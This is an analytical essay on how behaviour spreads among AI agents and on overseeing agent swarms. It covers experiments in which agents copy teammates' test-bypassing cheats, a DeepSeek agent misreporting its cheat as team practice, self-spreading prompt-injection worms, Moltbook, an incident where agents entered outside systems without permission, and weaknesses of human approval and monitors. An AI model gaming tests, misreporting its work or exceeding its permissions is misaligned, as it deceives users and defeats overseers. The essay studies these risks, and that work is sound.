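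Each agent received a programming problem whose visible tests contained one wrong expected value, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem. Agents in a team could open a file with the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted and the rest as rejected, so it rejected the correct code that honest agents submitted.

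The 94% and 4% seem to come from teams of 4 and 16 agents working live. If so, the two groups differed in more than what they saw. An agent saw only honest work if none of its teammates had cheated on that problem, and this happens most often on problems where the model is rarely tempted. Other experiments avoid this difficulty because Vaid decided what the file contained:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
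|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large, but Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, starts from a cheating rate of 44% instead of 4%. The likely reason is a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Luna cheated in 30 of 68 cases when it worked alone and read that sentence, while team agents with an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. So a good part of Luna's cheating came from the instructions rather than from a teammate.

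A teammate's cheat could spread because its acceptance looks like permission or because it shows other agents how to pass. Vaid's results support both explanations. When the file also noted that an audit had later overturned the acceptance, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. But most agents copied even a cheat labelled as rejected, since no other kind of code passed the faulty test. GPT-4.1's rate fell only from 86% to 80% when a header explained that the file was just for information, so developers can't rely on a label to stop agents from copying an example.

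Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so these results don't show which company's models best resist copying.

The influence faded when the conversation ended. On a new problem with an empty file, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh instance took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This is another reason to restart with a clean context, though the cheat might still spread through notes that describe it in detail.

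### One cheater among 256

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' previous code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. In the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round and 30% three rounds later.

In the first round, at least 15 agents must have started cheating on their own, because about 21 of the 191 agents that weren't planted (11%) cheated and the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Seeing honest colleagues fail may have prompted them. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' correct code fail, and none did when the file was empty. Copying probably explains the rest of the cheating, since 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

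On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though each network again had a planted cheater. In the formula, *p* was close to zero. Whether a shortcut spreads evidently depends heavily on the task.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. In teams of seven with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two. Once the file labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. When an honest agent left a note in the shared file instead of the chat, it made hardly any difference. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep most cheats from being labelled as accepted.

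These experiments probably overstate the danger for ordinary work, where honest code can pass on most tasks. Every task in the experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test that honest code could never pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the 20,111 agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Luna.

Excuses can spread too. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested seven models, and some agents received a chat message from a rule-breaking peer. Of the agents that then cheated, 13.7% described the act as normal practice, compared with 3.4% when the peer stayed silent. One DeepSeek agent called its cheat "the team's established practice" in its final report to the user, and a person who reads only that report might believe it.

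### Instructions that ask to be passed on

An example spreads when other agents happen to copy it, but an instruction can also include a request to pass it on. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated the first such text aimed at generative AI applications. In tests with three models of the time, it spread between email assistants and made them send spam or leak personal data. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), a survey of such attacks, describes work by Lee and Tiwari in which malicious instructions passed between the agents of one system, so that a weakness in one agent became a failure of the whole system.

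A successor from March 2026 attacked OpenClaw. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports that 63% of attempts succeeded across five models, and the text kept spreading from agent to agent. If that rate held for every contact, R would exceed one once each agent had two contacts. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates an agent's actions from the rest of the computer, stopped the spread completely, but in the publicly visible installations examined, owners had rarely switched it on.

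In *Mind Viruses*, researchers tested how text carrying an idea or goal, from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI, spread between agents. They used a small team that shared a coding project and a chain of agents that met briefly in pairs. The agents in the chain lost their context after each meeting and kept only their files, so an idea could persist only if it was written down.

Harmful goals spread less well than harmless ones, and leading models were mostly harder to infect. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to resist openly harmful goals completely, while Gemini 3 Flash often adopted them. In the team, Gemini agents that had adopted such a goal often discussed converting or shutting out agents that hadn't, but they rarely did anything truly harmful.

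The message often changed as it spread along the chain. Agents reworded it and blended it with the instructions they already had. In one chain, a text about American dominance became one about the importance of the Linux computers the agents ran on. By then the original goal was gone, but agents were still passing the text along at about the same rate. A monitor that searches for the original wording or goal could therefore miss later versions.

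A short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. This fits Vaid's finding that warnings work before a cheat has been accepted, because standing instructions are in the context before any message arrives. The researchers call the risk real but currently limited. That seems right for agents whose owners take these precautions, but *AgentWorm*'s survey of installations suggests that many owners don't.

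### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Unlike laboratory chains, the exchanges there had no known starting point. By 2 February the forum reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026).

Agents posted about consciousness, cryptocurrency and their owners. Some founded Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans, some wrote manifestos against humanity, and some appeared to be inventing a secret language. Elon Musk called the activity "the very early stages of the singularity."

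People were much more involved than the forum's rules suggested. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. An unsecured database also let people post as any agent. In Li's data, four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on a single day.

To estimate how many accounts acted on their own, Li used OpenClaw's heartbeat. An agent that posts only when its timer wakes it should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. Li measured the irregularity as

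```
CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap
```

and counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the first group, 54.8% into the second and 29.9% in between.

The measure is rough and probably undercounts autonomous agents. An agent may choose not to post on some heartbeats. If it posts at random on a share *q* of them, its CoV is √(1 − *q*), so an agent that posts on half of them scores 0.71 and falls in the middle group even with no human involvement. Interruptions can raise the score further. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours during the two weeks Li studied. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the rest of that time would score about 1.02 if the calculation includes the interruption, and would be classified as influenced by a person.

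Li uses the shutdown to check the method, because every agent had to log in again afterwards. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, which fits the idea that people were reconnecting their agents by hand. But over the following three days the share of regular accounts was unusually high, and Li's explanation for this, that such agents needed no manual reconfiguration, is inconsistent with the first explanation.

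Li also traced six famous themes to their first posts and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the timing of only four of the first posters could be classified. Four accounts picked at random would all fall outside the autonomous group about half the time:

```
(1 − 0.153)⁴ = 51%
```

Other evidence fits human involvement better. Posts against humanity fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it. The phrase "my human", which observers found striking, came from the platform's instructions to agents. People probably started or encouraged much of what became famous, but the exact shares are unreliable.

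### How little the agents talked

A theme could spread only if agents read and repeated it, no matter who started it. Most exchanges on Moltbook were too short for this to happen much. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second commented on one of the first's posts in about 1% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% in human networks. In the few longer threads, the characteristics of the opening post faded by half in less than one reply. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may have been only a thin imitation of human exchange, although short chains of contacts linked its agents.

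De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. As on human sites, a few posts and accounts received most of the activity, and interest in a post faded with time. These patterns don't show whether agents influenced one another, because a ranking that shows popular posts first could produce similar ones.

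*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) looked for influence more directly. It identified 10,323 cascades, nearly all of them phrases or memes that passed from agent to agent, and concluded that each further exposure makes an agent more likely to adopt a phrase, but by less and less. With *x* exposures, its formula is

```
log-odds of adoption = −4.88 + 0.328x − 0.0074x²
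```

If *x* is a plain count, this gives a probability of 1.0% after one exposure, 3.2% after five and 8.8% after ten. The gain per exposure grows over this range and shrinks only on the logarithmic scale. A second model in the same paper links each further exposure to a 47% lower rate of adoption at any given moment. These results don't establish whether repetition persuades agents, because agents interested in the same subject see and use the same phrases with or without influence.

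A study by Manik, which *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites, found language urging readers to act in 18.4% of Moltbook posts. Most of these were presumably harmless, but Li cites a count by the Simula Research Laboratory that found prompt injections in 2.6% of the content. An agent that reads 100 items at random would encounter at least one injection 93% of the time (1 − 0.974¹⁰⁰). Neither count measured how often agents obeyed.

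Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026).

Moltbook's agents were supposed to communicate, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents meant to work separately exchanged messages, took on each other's goals and entered outside systems without permission.

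## What these designs imply for autonomy and control

People call a system autonomous because it runs while nobody is there, because it chooses how to do a task, or because it chooses what to do in the first place. These three things often come apart:

| | Runs without a person present | Chooses the means | Chooses the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A daily reminder in ChatGPT | Always | Only the wording | No |
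| A coding agent fixing a failing test | Often, for minutes at a time | Which files to read, what to change, which commands to run | No, though it sets itself subtasks |
| OpenAI's 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes | For long stretches | Nearly everything about the proof | No, staff chose the problems and moved agents between them |

A guitar reminder can run for ten years without anyone looking at it, and nobody worries about it because it can do so little.

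The line between means and goals is blurry, because a subtask that is a means for the orchestrator is the whole goal for the subagent that receives it. Goals can also shift without anyone's permission, as they did in the July 2026 incident.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It describes five levels, based on the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice, the paper keeps the model, the tools and the request the same across all five. The request comes from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

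| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | They split the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can comment but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for things like passwords, or a yes to the report's format |
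| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read the logs or switch it off |

Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these five levels, traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work.

The levels mostly measure how absent a person can be and how much of the method the agent decides. They leave out the choice of goals, because at every level a user makes the initial request. They also leave out how much the agent can do, which Feng and colleagues call agency. Their example is an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator. Much like the guitar reminder, it has high autonomy and low agency.

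Their "user" may also be another AI. A subagent that asks its orchestrator for approval before every risky step is at level 4 even if no person reads anything. This matters for their main proposal, that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A buyer could infer from a level 4 certificate that someone or something approves the agent's actions, but not that a human does.

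Another problem is that the test Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels may mix autonomy with capability, which they want to keep separate. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it passes. If it fails, the user gives more help in each round until it succeeds. An agent designed to ask questions would stall without a user, so the design affects the result. But if two agents have the same design and one has a better model, that one may get a higher level.

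### What users do with permission requests

Level 4 depends on a person reading the requests. By default, Claude Code used to ask before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

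Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A user who stops Claude because it misunderstood the database is paying attention, but might still miss a command that leaks a password. Part of the rise in interruptions also comes from users approving fewer steps individually, since someone who approves every step can reject an action at the prompt and has less need to interrupt.

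The same study examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, so involvement was lower where mistakes were probably harder to spot. About 8,000 of the actions in the sample (0.8%) looked irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

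Anthropic also reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of about 18,000 coding sessions, suggests otherwise. Agents asked for clarification in 3.4% of turns, while users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of the Claude Code turns analysed. Including interruptions raises that figure to 50.2%, so users interrupted in at least 4.5% of those turns. The two sources cover different users and may define a question differently.

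According to *Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a post about Anthropic's numbers by the software company Unless. Many users had stopped receiving some or all of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

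An approval rate of 97% sounds damning but proves little by itself. If 99.9% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve even more. The share of dangerous commands that people catch is more informative. Unless gives this from Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers, where human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. At those rates

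```
people:            catch 10 × 0.136 ≈ 1, miss about 9
automated check:   catch 10 × 0.89  ≈ 9, miss about 1
```

A reviewer who approves 97% of the 10,000 also turns down 300 requests, nearly all of them harmless.

People review agents' commands better when they expect threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed over 40,000 rounds of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught two thirds of the threats, but about a third of the commands were threats and the players knew the game was testing them. Even so, 7% approved everything. Many of the 35% who caught every threat did so by also blocking a lot of safe commands.

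Careful users may focus on the code an agent writes rather than on the actions they approve. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The finished code doesn't show whether the agent read a private file while writing it.

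### Does supervising make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that tiredness does not fully explain this. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to take over when the machine fails. They cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

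They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers may use approvals as a training signal. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards smooth summaries, which make the next reviewer less careful. This is a hypothesis, and they present no case in which it has been shown to happen.

Their remedies include letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before asking for review, limiting in advance what it may do, rotating reviewers, and having people regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices, which approval rates can't measure. This would give a tired reviewer more to read, and they concede that it can turn into surveillance of employees.

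One could reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan the user has to keep in mind. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Anthropic's experienced users seem to have adapted, though it is still unclear whether they adapted well.

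Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to a classifier, a second model that checks each action, and made this the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. In its February study, it had already advised governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from that advice, but the catch rates support it.

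### The argument for banning swarms

If people overlook most dangerous commands from one agent, thousands of agents look hopeless. Davenport draws a legal conclusion from this. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly:

1. Agents need a human in the loop to behave well and accurately.
2. A human is in the loop only if people can keep track of what the agents do.
3. Above perhaps ten agents, no person or group of people can keep track.
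4. The potential for harm seems to grow with the number of agents.
5. So the law should ban large swarms.

The Navier–Stokes run is a good test of step 3. Its agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. At ten seconds per message, reading them takes

```
2,700,000 × 10 seconds = 27,000,000 seconds = 7,500 hours
```

which is almost four years of full-time work. To keep pace with the run, which took about 88 hours, 85 people would have had to read at any given moment, day and night. That isn't impossible. At $100 an hour it would cost $750,000, far less than the run itself. But each reader would see about one message in 85, and ten seconds is too short to judge a step in a proof.

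The messages were also the smaller part of what the agents produced, which came to about 130 billion tokens. If a token is three quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading everything would take 6.5 million hours, and reading one agent's share of 13 million tokens would take 650 hours.

Step 3 is right about large teams, but its limit of ten agents is too high if keeping track means reading everything, because a single agent on a hard problem can write more in four days than a person can read in three months of full-time work. If keeping track means knowing roughly what each agent is doing, ten may be about right, and a well-organised team of people could probably follow more.

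The evidence for step 4 is a list of break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including the July 2026 incident and attacks on a code-sharing site and Australian government websites. These are serious, but a list of failures doesn't show how the risk changes with the number of agents. To work that out, we would need to know how many large teams ran without trouble and how often single agents with the same tools caused trouble.

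A ban would also need a definition of a swarm. The agents in the July incident were not meant to work as a team, so a law against deliberately connecting agents would not have applied to them. A law against running more than ten agents at once, connected or not, would cover any company whose customers each use one agent.

### Overseeing without reading everything

The usual replies to Davenport reject step 2. People supervise factories and armies without reading every message, and they have at least four substitutes.

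People overseeing agents can check the outcome. Mathematicians could accept the Navier–Stokes proof without reading the agents' messages because Lean had checked it. This works when a check exists and only the result matters, but checking a proof doesn't show whether an agent broke into a server to find an idea.

Limiting an agent's permissions can prevent harm that a check of the outcome would miss. An agent with no internet access can't break into a website, however many other agents it works with. But the limits have to be enforced, and the July incident suggests that a written rule is not enough.

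They can read samples. If one message in a thousand discusses something forbidden, a person who reads 3,000 random messages, which takes about eight hours, will see at least one with probability

```
1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 95%
```

If only one message in the whole run reveals the plan, the chance of sampling it is about 1 in 900. Sampling can therefore detect repeated behavior but will usually miss a single act.

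Software can watch everything and pass anything suspicious to people. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 2.7 million messages, they have 27,000 false alarms to read, which takes 75 hours. As with voting and review, a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may overlook the same things they do. Davenport knows that automated monitoring is a possible reply, and notes that researchers at Google DeepMind, who also count on agents to monitor each other, admit that how to do this is an important unsolved problem.

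None of the four is sufficient alone, but their weaknesses differ. The strongest case for a ban is therefore narrower than Davenport's. It covers teams of any size that can take irreversible actions, produce results nobody can check, and have limits only in their prompts. The case is weak for a team that proves theorems in a sealed environment, even if the team has ten thousand agents.

### Plans that people can read

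Sampling and monitoring both rely on an agent's text to reveal what it is trying to do. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the same assumption central to their argument that such agents are unusually safe. Their examples include Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and the characters of Smallville, which store goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, so a person can read and change an agent's goals.

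Some writers compare language agents with agents that learn a goal from numerical rewards. In one experiment, researchers tried to train a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent can receive the instruction in English, and its model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it. Similarly, agents that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys even when they had more than they needed. A language agent should stop collecting them at that point if its model captures what keys are for.

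They then estimate the effect on the risk that humans permanently lose control over an artificial general intelligence. They start from Joseph Carlsmith's estimates of four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems will then seek power, that this will permanently disempower humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

```
Carlsmith:              0.40 × 0.65  × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10%
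with language agents:   0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05%
more cautious version:  0.20 × 0.49  × 0.20 × 0.95 ≈ 1.9%
```

The reductions are their own judgments, so the results vary. The risk falls by a factor of about 200 in one version and five in the other, and they summarize the overall reduction as a factor of about ten.

The contrast between language agents and reward-trained agents is weaker now that companies use reinforcement learning to train the models inside language agents. This brings back the problem of agents earning reward without doing the intended task. One robot, rewarded for raising the bottom face of a brick, flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. A language agent does much the same thing when it writes code that fits only the tests, even though its prompt tells it in plain English not to bypass them.

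Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that the underlying model might have goals of its own. They argue that nobody tells the model its output drives an agent, and that it could pursue a long plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where people could find it. The first point no longer holds, because current prompts describe the tools and often tell the model outright that it is an agent. The need to store the plan is still a real obstacle to long-term deception, provided that someone or something searches the memory and the plan doesn't look innocent.

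Another objection is that an agent's written reasoning may not be the real reason for its action. A 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues found that a hint in the prompt could sway GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which would then give a justification that didn't mention the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reply fails for agents that read web pages, emails and each other's messages, all of which can contain hints. The second is based on an informal test of one old model.

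Readable goals can also go wrong without any deception. When a harness compacts an agent's history, the model rewrites its own instructions, as it may have done before the email deletion. The agent's goal would still be readable, but it would no longer be the user's.

In 2024, Inchul Yum raised the opposite objection, that agents which are easy to direct are also easy to direct towards harm. ChaosGPT's owner only had to type "destroy humanity" to give it that goal. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, accepts that there may be a trade-off but replies that Yum would have to show that making agents easier to direct adds more expected harm from misuse than it removes from loss of control. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as surveillance, would come with better AI even if it were no easier to direct. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't establish how large either effect is.

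Plain language makes agents easier to inspect than a network that turns camera images straight into movements. Software can search plans for forbidden steps, and a person can correct a plan in a sentence. That is a good reason to keep agents' reasoning and messages in ordinary language, but it doesn't justify cutting the estimated risk by a factor of 200. Such a cut assumes that the text accurately reflects the agents' reasoning and plans, and that somebody acts on it in time.

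### Well-behaved agents in a badly behaved group

Overseers may also need to look at how the whole group of agents behaves, rather than at one agent's plan. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a hypothetical fleet of a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with a catch. This rewards the boats that ignored the warning, so fewer may turn back next time. If a tenth of the boats still heeding the warnings stopped doing so after each trip, 48 of the original 90 would still be turning back after six trips.

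They use "unruly swarms" to mean groups of agents whose interactions produce behavior that nobody could foresee by aligning each agent on its own. They expect such swarms because a collection of aligned agents isn't necessarily aligned as a collective, and because no real environment will contain only aligned agents.

The boats illustrate only the second reason. With agents, the pressure would probably work through their owners. An agent that loses a sale because it won't mislead a supplier stays honest, but its owner may replace it with a less scrupulous one. Some models lied to suppliers in the simulated vending business, which suggests that agents can be tempted to do this.

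Agents can cause harm together even when none of them misbehaves. Suppose 10,000 agents each look up a fact on the same small website, and each limits itself to one request per second. Together they send 10,000 requests a second and take the site down. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when Carlini's 16 instances, none of which did anything wrong by the standards of its own task, all fixed the same bug and overwrote one another's work.

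The claim is logically true. How much it matters depends on what counts as well-behaved. If good behavior includes considering what would happen if every agent did the same, the polite agents would have slowed down. But each would have needed to know how many others there were, and prompts rarely include that. Giving agents better information about the group, or having the website enforce a limit, would solve this case more reliably than improving the agents' character.

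How individual models are trained still affects how safely a group of them behaves. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's cheat, and early warnings from honest agents stopped most others from copying it. Bariach and Law agree that safer agents make a safer environment, but they call for as much investment in the rules and incentives between agents as in the agents themselves. They don't show that the two deserve equal investment.

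Being in a group could also change how individual instances behave. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that messages on the shared board in the July incident may have led instances to see themselves as parts of a swarm, which may have changed what they were willing to do. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by giving instances the same task with and without such messages.

When agents belong to different owners, it is also unclear who should fix a bad result. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. If many companies' agents together push up a price, each company can truthfully say that its agent followed instructions.

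### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would set the limit earlier than Davenport, at the single agent. They rank systems by what the model's output controls. At the lowest level, a program only prints the output. At higher levels, the output determines which branch of the code runs, then which tool is used, then whether the loop continues. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it.

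"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how giving up human control affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and truthfulness. It finds that only the risks grow for privacy, safety and security, while both benefits and risks grow for others, such as efficiency and assistance. The paper concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and recommends agents that leave people some control. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

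Whether fully autonomous agents exist yet depends on the definition. Mitchell and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". The definition would cover Codex, Claude Code and even Auto-GPT without the quoted words, but as written it excludes a coding agent in a sealed environment, however long it runs alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which can only be true under a strict reading.

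In the Navier–Stokes run, the agents wrote and ran code for days without anyone approving each step, and the benefit was considerable. Staff could still redirect them, and did. The run therefore supports giving agents wide freedom in how they pursue a goal, but it isn't evidence for removing people altogether.

Feng and colleagues address this position directly. They accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they allow two exceptions. A person's intervention may make the result worse, for example when the material is too complex for the user to understand. And an agent in a closed environment may be unable to affect anything outside it. The first exception is weaker than it looks, because a user who can't understand the material also can't tell when to press the off-switch, which is the only control left at level 5. The second is more convincing, but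 the safety then comes from the closed environment.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control over AI agents even if artificial general intelligence could, as supporters of full autonomy hope, help with problems such as hunger and climate change and make up for human error. The supporters give no reason why solving climate change would require an agent that nobody can stop.

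A harder objection comes from the later paper on oversight, which Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote. If people who supervise agents lose the skill to do it, keeping some human control may mean little more than keeping a person who clicks "approve". The officers in 1980 could compare the first set of instruments with an independent one, whereas a user who approves a command usually has only the agent's own description of what the command is for.
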